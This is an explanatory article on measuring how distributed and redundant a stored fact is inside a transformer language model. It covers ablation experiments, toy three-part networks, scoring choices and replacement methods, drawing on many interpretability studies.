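# Measuring how distributed a stored fact is inside a neural network

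## What spread and redundancy mean for a stored fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The model has no outside source for this fact, so whatever produces the answer is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

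A network's weights contain no readable entry for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", so researchers disable pieces of the network and check whether it still gives the right answer. These experiments can measure a fact's spread, which is the number of pieces that must work together to produce it, and its redundancy, which is how well it survives the loss of pieces. It is easy to confuse the two. A fact that disappears after one small cut may still have been spread over several pieces, as an example with a three-piece network shows.

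### Facts and parts

Here, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), the running example in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026). *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) turns triples such as (house, IsA, building) into sentences, "A house is a building", and records how confidently the model supplies the last word. Capitals, languages and birthplaces fit this form, though much knowledge, such as how to write a sonnet, does not. One triple can answer many differently worded questions.

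The network that answers those questions is almost always a transformer, a design that stacks many similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a running sum. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Its attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions and write it into the current one. Its feed-forward block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares it to a bank of sliders, one for each property, which heads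 and feed-forward blocks move up or down. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Since everything enters by addition, the score for "Paris" splits into terms:

score(Paris) = term from the starting vector + terms from all attention heads + terms from all feed-forward blocks

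The split is exact if one holds a rescaling step fixed. Counting the large terms in this sum is not enough to measure a fact's spread, because later layers take in what earlier layers wrote. Removing an early head therefore changes the later terms too. To learn what depends on what, a researcher has to intervene on a weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer. "Part" here means whichever of these units the researcher counts.

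In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, processes capital-city prompts that combine 15 phrasings with 15 countries. Two heads that stood out, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 (counting from zero), attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the final position, where the model has to produce its answer. A late feed-forward block then takes "France" and adds a vector that points toward "Paris". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had already found that a key step in such tasks is a simple addition of this sort, usually by feed-forward blocks. But head 8 of layer 9 can also map some countries to their capitals by itself. So even this small model has both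 a path in which the feed-forward block depends on earlier heads and something like a shortcut.

### Storage and expression

A model can store a fact but fail to express it. The fact is stored if the weights contain what the model needs to supply it, and expressed if the model gives the object when asked in a particular way.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the object, and had it either finish the statement or answer a direct question placed after the passage. A fact counted as stored if the model was correct in more than half of the gradable attempts at either task. The stricter test of knowledge required the model to pass on all of four questions without the passage, two of which gave the object and asked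 for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models at the time, stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed the knowledge test on roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models stored but could not recall directly.

The storage test also measures what the model expresses, but with the most helpful prompt available. Passing is good evidence that the fact is in the weights, while failing is weaker evidence that it is absent, because another prompt or a measurement inside the network might still find it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model held an answer perfectly by the study's measure of internal knowledge but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

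The same gap appears when researchers disable parts on purpose. Elhelo and colleagues searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for the heads and neurons that support facts about which country a landmark is in, separately for each question format, and set their outputs to zero. Accuracy on direct answers fell by 20–72%, depending on the format. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell by only 12–30%, so the remaining weights could still supply many of the answers. Experiments like this one count the parts used to express a fact under the prompts and answering style the researcher chose.

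### Two ways of counting

Ablating a part means replacing its output with a value that should not carry the information under study; zero is the simplest choice. Take a network with n parts. For any set S of them, let works(S) equal 1 if the model still produces the fact when a researcher ablates every part outside S, and 0 if it does not. Then:

- The smallest sufficient set is the set S with the fewest members for which works(S) = 1. Its size measures spread.
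- The smallest erasing set is the set R with the fewest members for which works(all parts except R) = 0. Its size measures redundancy.

One definition starts from a network with everything ablated and the other from a network with everything intact. Experiments on real models use the same two starting points. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring parts of a disrupted run tests whether they are sufficient for the behavior, that disrupting parts of a normal run tests whether they are necessary, and that neither result implies the other. Researchers still mistakenly infer one from the other. In the usual form of this mistake, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it, an experiment shows that intervening on a set of parts shifts the output, and the researchers present that set as the mechanism,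 although other sets may be just as sufficient.

Reliability engineers have a similar pair of ideas. A minimal path is a smallest group of working components that keeps a system running, and a minimal cut set is a smallest group whose failure stops it. *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic* (2021) describes both.

Many authors call a set "minimal" if it needs all of its members, whether or not a smaller set exists elsewhere. Suppose part A alone can supply the fact, and so can B and C together. The pair {B, C} is minimal in this sense, since dropping either part makes it insufficient, but it is not the smallest sufficient set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a set that needs all of its members subset-minimal and a set of the smallest possible size cardinally minimal. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual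 Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use "minimal" for sets of layers from which no layer can be removed, and point out that one fact may have several such sets of different lengths. Spread, as defined above, refers to the size of the smallest set of all, which is usually impractical to compute in a real model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads. Finding a sufficient set of ten heads shows that the smallest one has ten or fewer, and the same is true of erasing sets.

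### Three toy networks

Consider networks with just three parts, A, B and C, and three different rules for when the model produces "Paris".

In the all-of-three network, the answer depends on every part. For example, A might carry the subject, B might carry the relation, and C might turn the combination into the object. Ablating any one of them removes the fact. If all three are ablated, restoring only one does not recover the fact, because the other two are still missing.

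The one-of-three network holds three interchangeable copies of the fact, in parts A, B and C. Ablating one or two of these parts doesn't change the answer, because any remaining copy is enough to produce it. The network loses the fact only when all three are ablated, and restoring any one of them then brings the answer back.

The two-of-three network needs any two of its three parts to produce the answer. Ablating one part leaves two, so the answer doesn't change. Restoring one part to the fully ablated network isn't enough to bring the answer back. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time, in both directions, would record no effect and might conclude that A, B and C have nothing to do with France, even though together they are the entire mechanism.

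| Network | Ablating one part | Restoring one part | Smallest erasing set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-of-three | Erases the fact | No effect | 1 | 3 |
| One-of-three | No effect | Recovers the fact | 3 | 1 |
| Two-of-three | No effect | No effect | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns are related because an erasing set must include at least one member of every sufficient set. Any sufficient set it missed would remain intact and supply the answer. In the two-of-three network, the sufficient pairs are AB, AC and BC. No single part belongs to all three pairs, but any two parts include a member of each, so the smallest erasing set has two members. Hadad and colleagues prove the general rule for cases where adding parts to a working set never stops it from working. If any k of n equal parts are enough, the smallest sufficient set has k members and the smallest erasing set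 has n − k + 1. Engineers call these arrangements k-out-of-n systems, and *Efficient multicut enumeration of k-out-of-n:F … systems* (2017) treats series and parallel wiring as special cases of them.

A small erasing set does not show that a fact is stored in one place. If the all-of-three network had a thousand parts, all of them necessary, its smallest erasing set would still have one member. The same is true of a thousand-part network in which one part stores the fact and the other 999 are idle. A researcher who knew only that one ablation had erased the fact could not tell the two networks apart, although the smallest sufficient set has a thousand members in the first and one in the second. A large erasing set does not show that a fact is widely spread either, since each copy in the one-of-three network is complete in itself.

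In GPT-2 models, Bayazit and colleagues found sparse sets of weights whose removal suppressed a chosen group of facts and left other knowledge largely intact. This is evidence that the facts depend on those weights. Testing whether the weights could supply the facts with the rest of the network ablated takes a separate experiment.

### Where real networks differ

Real models contain approximations of the toy networks. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head, to an OR gate, the logic behind the one-of-three network. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze a model's internal connections as a mixture of AND gates (every input necessary), OR gates (one input enough) and ADDER gates (inputs that each contribute an amount). They prove a result for connections that parallels the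 table. The smallest set of connections that preserves the behavior includes every input to each AND gate and one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal breaks the behavior includes one input to each AND gate and every input to each OR gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions.

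The ADDER gate is probably the most realistic of the three, and it complicates the counting. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies four mechanisms that add to the score of the right answer, including heads that attend to the subject, heads that attend to the relation and heads that attend to both. Each mechanism also adds to the scores of some wrong answers, and the four together do better than any one alone.

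Suppose A, B and C each add one point to the score for "Paris", and the strongest rival, "Lyon", has 2.5 points. The model then needs all three parts to answer correctly. If "Lyon" has 1.5 points, any two parts are enough, and if it has 0.5, any one is enough. The parts contribute the same amount in each case, so all three toy networks can be the same mechanism with different thresholds. A reported spread or redundancy therefore means little without the score and threshold used to measure it.

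Parts can also work against each other. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer of the models they studied suppresses the correct answer, so removing a part may raise the score for "Paris". When parts oppose each other, the relation between erasing sets and sufficient sets can break. Hadad and colleagues give a small logic circuit in which one part computes the right output and two others cancel each other out. Removing one of the canceling parts makes the output wrong, because nothing offsets the other, but removing both makes it right again. Likewise, an ablation that stops a language model from producing a fact might have removed a part that was offsetting another, and a further ablation could bring the fact back.

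### Why someone who wants a fact removed should care

A developer may want to remove a fact from a model, such as someone's home address or a step in making a weapon. If the fact behaves like the all-of-three network, ablating one part stops the answer but leaves the other two parts working. Replacing the missing part would restore the fact, and a little further training might be enough to do that. If the fact behaves like the one-of-three network, the developer can delete two complete copies, see no change in the answers, and wrongly conclude that those parts were irrelevant.

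If a model fails to state a fact after an ablation, that is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone. Elhelo and colleagues warn that removal methods aimed at one question format may leave the fact intact in another, or let the model recover it by reasoning step by step.

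## Choosing the questions, the parts and the score

Before ablating anything, a researcher has to choose the questions that test for the fact, the units to count as parts, and the score used to judge whether an answer has survived. Each choice can change the measured spread and redundancy, even for the same model and fact.

### Questions and control facts

A model that can no longer complete "The capital of France is" may still give the answer to a differently worded question, so researchers ask for a fact in several wordings, and preferably in several kinds of task. Elhelo and colleagues used six tasks, with ten wordings for each: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the correct option from several, choosing a wrong option from several, and judging a statement true or false. In the multiple-choice tasks they also moved the correct option through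 every position, so that a model that tends to pick the first option would not appear to have stored the fact. They found that a model can use different parts for the same fact in different tasks, so a measurement made with open questions alone may not hold for multiple choice.

A researcher who asks several questions needs a rule for combining the answers, and the choice of rule can determine whether a fact looks spread across parts or stored redundantly. Suppose a model uses only part A to answer an open question about France and only part B to answer a multiple-choice one. If the fact counts as present only when the model gets both right, the smallest sufficient set is {A, B}, and ablating either part erases the fact. If one right answer is enough, either part is sufficient by itself, and the researcher has to ablate both to erase the fact. Someone who wants to remove a home address needs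 the second rule, because the address still leaks if even one question brings it out.

The result also depends on which questions the researcher uses to search for the important parts. *Neuron Persona Library* catalogs all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. If noise makes one neuron in a thousand look important on a given set of prompts, a search through all of them will find about 440 by chance. On new wordings with independent noise, fewer than one of those 440 should look important again. Elhelo and colleagues therefore searched with five wordings per task and tested the result on two others.

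In a famous case of this error from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher can guard against this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model or by ablating randomly chosen sets of the same size.

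Control facts help to separate the loss of one fact from general damage. For (France, capital, Paris), the most useful controls share one element with the target. The capital of Italy shares the relation, the official language of France shares the subject, and the city where the Eiffel Tower stands shares the object. Controls that share the object are easy to forget. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about the password cracker John the Ripper. Ablating this neuron to remove the password cracker fact could also weaken the Gospel fact, and control questions about other software would not reveal that damage.

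A search can also use control facts to avoid any part of the network that matters to them. The controls used in the search are no longer an independent test. Elhelo and colleagues used 75% of their control facts in the search and kept 25% for the evaluation.

### Weights, neurons, heads and layers

Which of two facts is more distributed can depend on whether we count neurons or layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each. Suppose one fact depends on ten neurons, each in a different layer, and another depends on 3,000 neurons in a single layer. The first fact involves about 0.002% of the neurons but 28% of the layers, so it is far more concentrated than the second by neuron count and far more diffuse by layer count.

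Counts of different kinds of parts can't be converted into one another. If the neurons of one layer are enough to supply a fact, the smallest sufficient set could contain anywhere from 1 to 12,288 neurons. Each neuron in turn has thousands of weights, and heads do a different job from neurons. Bayazit and colleagues searched for sets of individual weights, whereas Elhelo and colleagues searched for sets of whole heads and neurons, so the sizes of their sets are not comparable. Ablating a large unit such as a layer also disables every neuron in it, including those that have nothing to do with the fact.

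Converting counts to percentages does not solve the problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Qwen that sends each token to a few specialized feed-forward blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore look more concentrated by share and more diffuse by count. Both studies measured text prediction in general, and a single fact may need far fewer neurons.

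Even within one feed-forward block, the count can depend on which parts a researcher chooses. The parts can be the neurons' activations (how strongly each neuron responds) or the coordinates of the block's output, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. If the only active neuron has activation 2 and output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the block's output is (1, −1, 1, 1), so the researcher would count either one neuron or four coordinates.

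In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters in Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how strongly each unit influenced the model's choice of word, kept the most influential units, and set the others to their average values. On 40 new pairs, the sets they needed were about 100 times smaller when the units were activations than when they were output coordinates.

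With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues needed about the same number of units with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-describe a model's internal values using a few active features at a time. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the chosen neurons and keeping everything else. The preference almost disappeared, which is evidence against a backup route outside the set. But 200 is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two.

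### What a single neuron does

Many researchers have doubted that neurons are worth counting. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. A fact might then involve hundreds of neurons that also help store other facts, but only a few units of another kind, such as patterns of activation across neurons.

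*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to more than one concept even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose one concept raises the activation of two neurons, and a second concept raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. The two patterns don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both concepts. Each concept has a spread of two if we count neurons and one if we count patterns.

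In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood, but cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one role. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are mixed. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

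This evidence makes neurons more attractive as units, but a fact can still depend on many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons passed their cut-off for influence. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The 23 neurons make the computation easier to follow, but their number doesn't measure how distributed the fact is, because people chose them for their meaning.

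Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons tied to a person, place or other subject. For each of 200 popular subjects, they found the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts naming it, then multiplied that neuron's activation by a negative number. When they set Barack Obama's neuron to −3 times its normal activation, the score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. Flipping a neuron's sign is a stronger intervention than ablating it, because the neuron then pushes the network in the opposite direction, so the result does not show that removing the neuron would erase the facts.

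Yona and colleagues also tested whether the neuron could restore answers. They replaced the subject's name with "X", gave that position the average internal values for many subjects, and activated the neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% when they used the average values alone or activated another subject's neuron. The rest of the network was intact, so the neuron may only identify the subject while other parts supply the fact. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as giving access to distributed circuits. They also chose the activation strength that worked best for each subject, which may inflate the result, and the effect was much weaker in some other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 neurons passed the suppression test, but only five of those could restore answers.

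Their list of neurons also shows why controls should include entities closely related to the target. The search picked the same neuron for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid. Comparing entities as distantly related as Obama and Trump would not reveal that kind of overlap.

### Probability, log-odds, rank and accuracy

The researcher can score an answer by its probability p, its log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), its rank among all possible next tokens, or its accuracy, meaning whether it ranks first. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.999. Ablating part A lowers it to 0.95, and then ablating part B as well lowers it to 0.60.

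| State of the model | Probability | Log-odds | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 1 |
| Without A | 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.051 | 1 |
| Without A and B | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.511 | 1 |

Losing A lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.049 and losing B lowers it by 0.35, so A looks almost unimportant. In log-odds, the drops are 3.96 for A and 2.54 for B, so A matters more. Losing A reduces the odds on "Paris" from 999:1 to 19:1, but the probability barely changes because it is saturated, meaning too close to its maximum to reflect the difference. Log-probability saturates in the same way, and rank and accuracy do not change at all.

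Now suppose that A and B contribute independently to the log-odds, and that B is ablated first. Ablating B alone lowers the log-odds to 4.37, a probability of about 0.988. Ablating either part alone therefore barely changes the probability, while ablating both lowers it substantially. Two parts that back each other up would give the same pattern, but here neither compensates for the other. The log-odds distinguish the two cases because, with a true backup, ablating A alone would leave them near 6.91.

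The margin is still a form of robustness. If the fact counts as present whenever "Paris" comes first, this model can lose both A and B and still keep the fact. But it keeps the fact because "Paris" started far enough ahead to stay first without them. The model has no second copy, and a developer would be wrong to infer one from this result.

Log-odds can mislead when the answer's probability is already very low. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the log-odds by 6.9, as much as a fall from 0.999 to 0.5, though in the first case the model was never likely to give the answer. Similarly, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Arora and colleagues used the difference between the model's scores for two candidate answers. That difference has no ceiling, but it ignores every other token.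 If an ablation makes "the" the most likely next word, the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" may not change.

Many studies, including those of Yona and colleagues and Elhelo and colleagues, score only the first token of the answer. This makes no difference for a one-token answer, but a model about to output "New Delhi" could be marked correct when the answer is "New York".

A score also needs a suitable zero point. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a probability p of 0.25 on the correct answer is no evidence of stored knowledge. One correction is (p − 0.25) / 0.75, which turns 0.25 into 0 and 0.70 into 0.60. Yona and colleagues set their baseline by replacing the subject with names the model had not seen, which accounts for answers that can be guessed from the question alone. Arora and colleagues used the score after ablating every unit under study as their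 baseline. If this badly damages the network, the baseline is so low that even a poor subset of the units appears to recover most of the performance. In a reply to Bushnaq, the commenter leogao makes this complaint about baselines that set values to zero, saying they give "misleadingly big numbers".

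## Choosing what replaces a removed part

A researcher who ablates a part can replace its output with zero, but many experiments use its average output, its output on another prompt, or a constant chosen to reduce the network's performance as little as possible. The choice of replacement can change whether the part looks essential.

### Five kinds of replacement

Let A(x) be the output of part A on prompt x. Let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when the researcher sets part A to a and leaves the rest of the network to run as usual. With a = A(x), nothing changes, and M(x, a) is the intact model's output M(x). The methods differ in their choice of a:

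| Method | Value of a |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the mean of A(x′) over a set of reference prompts x′ |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for one reference prompt x′, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an altered version of x |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant a that minimizes the mean of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over a set of prompts x |

A head or feed-forward block outputs a vector, so the replacement for that output is a vector too. Researchers often compute a separate mean or constant for each token position.

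In counterfactual ablation, the researcher writes a prompt π(x) that keeps most of x but changes the information under study. If x is "The capital of France is", π(x) could be "The capital of Italy is". Many papers use the name "resample ablation" for this method too, since it also takes a value from another prompt.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last method in the table in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the ablated model gives every token the same probability as the intact model and grows as their probabilities differ more. The mean of L over the prompts, called the ablation gap, measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the part's mean activation and adjust it in small steps that reduce the gap, much as in ordinary training.

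### One network, conflicting verdicts

Suppose parts A and B each output 5 on "The capital of France is", and the model answers "Paris" if their outputs sum to at least 6. On the reference prompts, which are about other subjects, each part outputs 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

Replacing A's output with zero leaves a sum of 0 + 5 = 5, so the model loses the fact. Mean ablation replaces it with 2, the mean of 0 and 4, which leaves 2 + 5 = 7, so the model keeps the fact. Resampling replaces it with either 0 or 4, which leaves 5 or 9, so the model keeps the fact half the time. Mean-ablating both parts leaves 2 + 2 = 4, so the model loses the fact.

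| Method | Sum without A | Sum without A and B | Smallest erasing set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 (lost) | 0 (lost) | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 7 (kept) | 4 (lost) | 2 | 1 |
| Resample | 5 or 9 (kept half the time) | 0, 4 or 8 (kept a quarter of the time) | 1 or 2 | 2 or 1 |

A researcher who used zero ablation would conclude that the model needs both parts and that the fact has no redundancy. With mean ablation, the researcher would conclude that either part is enough and the other is a backup. With resampling, the conclusion depends on how often the model must be right for the fact to count as present. If at least half of the draws is the threshold, either part is enough, but if the model must be right in more than half, it needs both. The table assumes that replacements for A and B are drawn independently, so both are 4 in a quarter of the draws, and the model then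 says "Paris" even though neither part is responding to France.

The conflict comes from the parts' usual level of output. Each part outputs 2 on average and adds 3 in response to France. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. The two averages add up to 4, and the model needs a total of 6 to say "Paris", so either part's response to France is enough to make up the difference. The information about France is therefore redundant, but zero-ablating one part also removes its average, which leaves a total of only 5.

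### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can harm a model by deleting information that the part carried about the prompt or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may process the prompt as if it were a different one. It may also receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

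They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, two possible answers, and one part that tells the inputs apart. If the inputs are France and Italy, and an ablation only deletes the part's information, a sensible model would give "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence from its original answer would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the part's output for Italy while the model is processing France, the model gives "Rome" a probability of 1 and "Paris" a probability of 0. The divergence is then infinite, even though the part only carried information about which of the two countries was the input.

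Replacing a part's output with zero can also distort a model's later computation. If the part normally outputs about 2, an output of 0 is unusual, and later layers may respond to it as they would to a strong signal. Zero would be more neutral in a network trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy, so it would change the property the researcher wants to measure.

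One argument for resampling and counterfactual ablation is that they only set a part to values it would actually take. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this argument in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models. The mean, by contrast, may be a value the part never produces, like the 2 in the example above. Li and Janson object that a realistic value for one part does not make the whole state realistic. Neurons in the same layer are so closely related that a researcher can usually work out one neuron's value from the others, so almost any replacement creates a combination the model would never produce. Even a realistic signal for Italy still gives the wrong information to a model answering a question about France.

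The case for optimal ablation starts with replacements that don't depend on the prompt. They all delete everything the part could contribute about the prompt, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from what it inserts. The replacement that does the least damage therefore gives the best estimate of the damage from deletion alone.

A short proof shows that optimal ablation has the smallest gap. For any constant a, let

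g(a) = the mean of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the prompts x.

By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a. If a method chooses its replacement R independently of the prompt, the average gap when R = a is g(a), because knowing R gives no information about the prompt. The method's overall gap is the average of g(R) over its possible choices, so it is at least g(a*). This covers zero and mean ablation, which always use the same R, and resampling, which draws R at random.

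The result does not cover counterfactual ablation, because that method's replacement depends on the prompt and may pass on useful information about it. The result also concerns the average over a set of prompts, so another constant may do less damage on one particular fact. The mean is optimal when the model's output depends linearly on the part, L is the squared error, and the part's output is independent of how strongly the rest of the network responds to it. Language models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice for them.

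### The size of the difference in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time. They used prompts from indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with other random names. The correct answer is a name already in the prompt, so the test does not measure recall of stored facts.

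| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median part | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Average gap over all parts | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

If the argument about deletion is right, misleading information caused about 89% of the damage from zero ablation of the median part, compared with 67% for mean ablation and 82% for resampling.

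The small gaps alone can't confirm the argument, since optimal ablation produces small gaps by design. The rank correlations are better evidence. Counterfactual ablation limits misleading signals in a different way, by keeping most of the prompt the same, and it ranked the parts in nearly the same order as optimal ablation. The two methods give similar gaps for the median part, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of parts must look far more important under that method.

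The replacement also affects how small a sufficient set can be. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections that reproduce the model's behavior when all the others are ablated. They counted 32,491 connections between parts in the model. When they kept 1,000, the gap for the best sets was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. A researcher who sets a fixed limit on the gap would therefore need fewer connections with optimal ablation, and would report a smaller spread.

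That number may be too low. Li and Janson acknowledge that a well-chosen constant could activate a mechanism that the intact model did not rely on. They think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because duplicates would waste capacity. But whether duplicates exist is the question that someone studying redundancy is trying to answer. A developer who wants to remove a fact also needs to know about any routes to it that the model doesn't normally use.

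### What each replacement leaves behind

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps information that stays the same, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Suppose a researcher averages a part's output over 15 ways of asking for the capital of France. France, the relation and the answer are the same in all 15, so the average may contain the whole fact, and replacing the part's output with that average may change almost nothing. In the two-part network, A outputs 5 on each of these prompts, so its mean is also 5 and the ablated network is identical to the intact one.

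Averaging over prompts about the capitals of many countries removes the information about France but keeps the information that the question is about a capital. A part that carries the relation (here, "capital of") would then look unimportant. To remove the relation as well, the researcher needs reference prompts about other relations, such as languages and currencies.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true mechanism is known. At each position in a string of letters, the model computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the letters' positions, which are the same in every string. Because resampling leaves this information in place, the connection appears unnecessary. It appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods that used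 or approximated resampling had seemed to miss part of the mechanism, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the connections that matter under resampling.

Information can also leak into a mean by accident. If one reference prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position comes from that prompt alone. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

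Resampling doesn't remove information that the two prompts share. If the replacement for "The capital of France is" comes from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a part that promotes "Paris" may continue to promote it. With counterfactual prompts, the researcher explicitly chooses what changes and what stays the same, and Mueller and colleagues note that these prompts largely define the task. If the researcher replaces France with Italy, the experiment tests what makes the model produce "Paris" rather than "Rome". It doesn't detect parts that lead the model to name a capital city, because they behave the same way on both prompts. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes a similar point about sentences with two names, where swapping the names and changing the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary.

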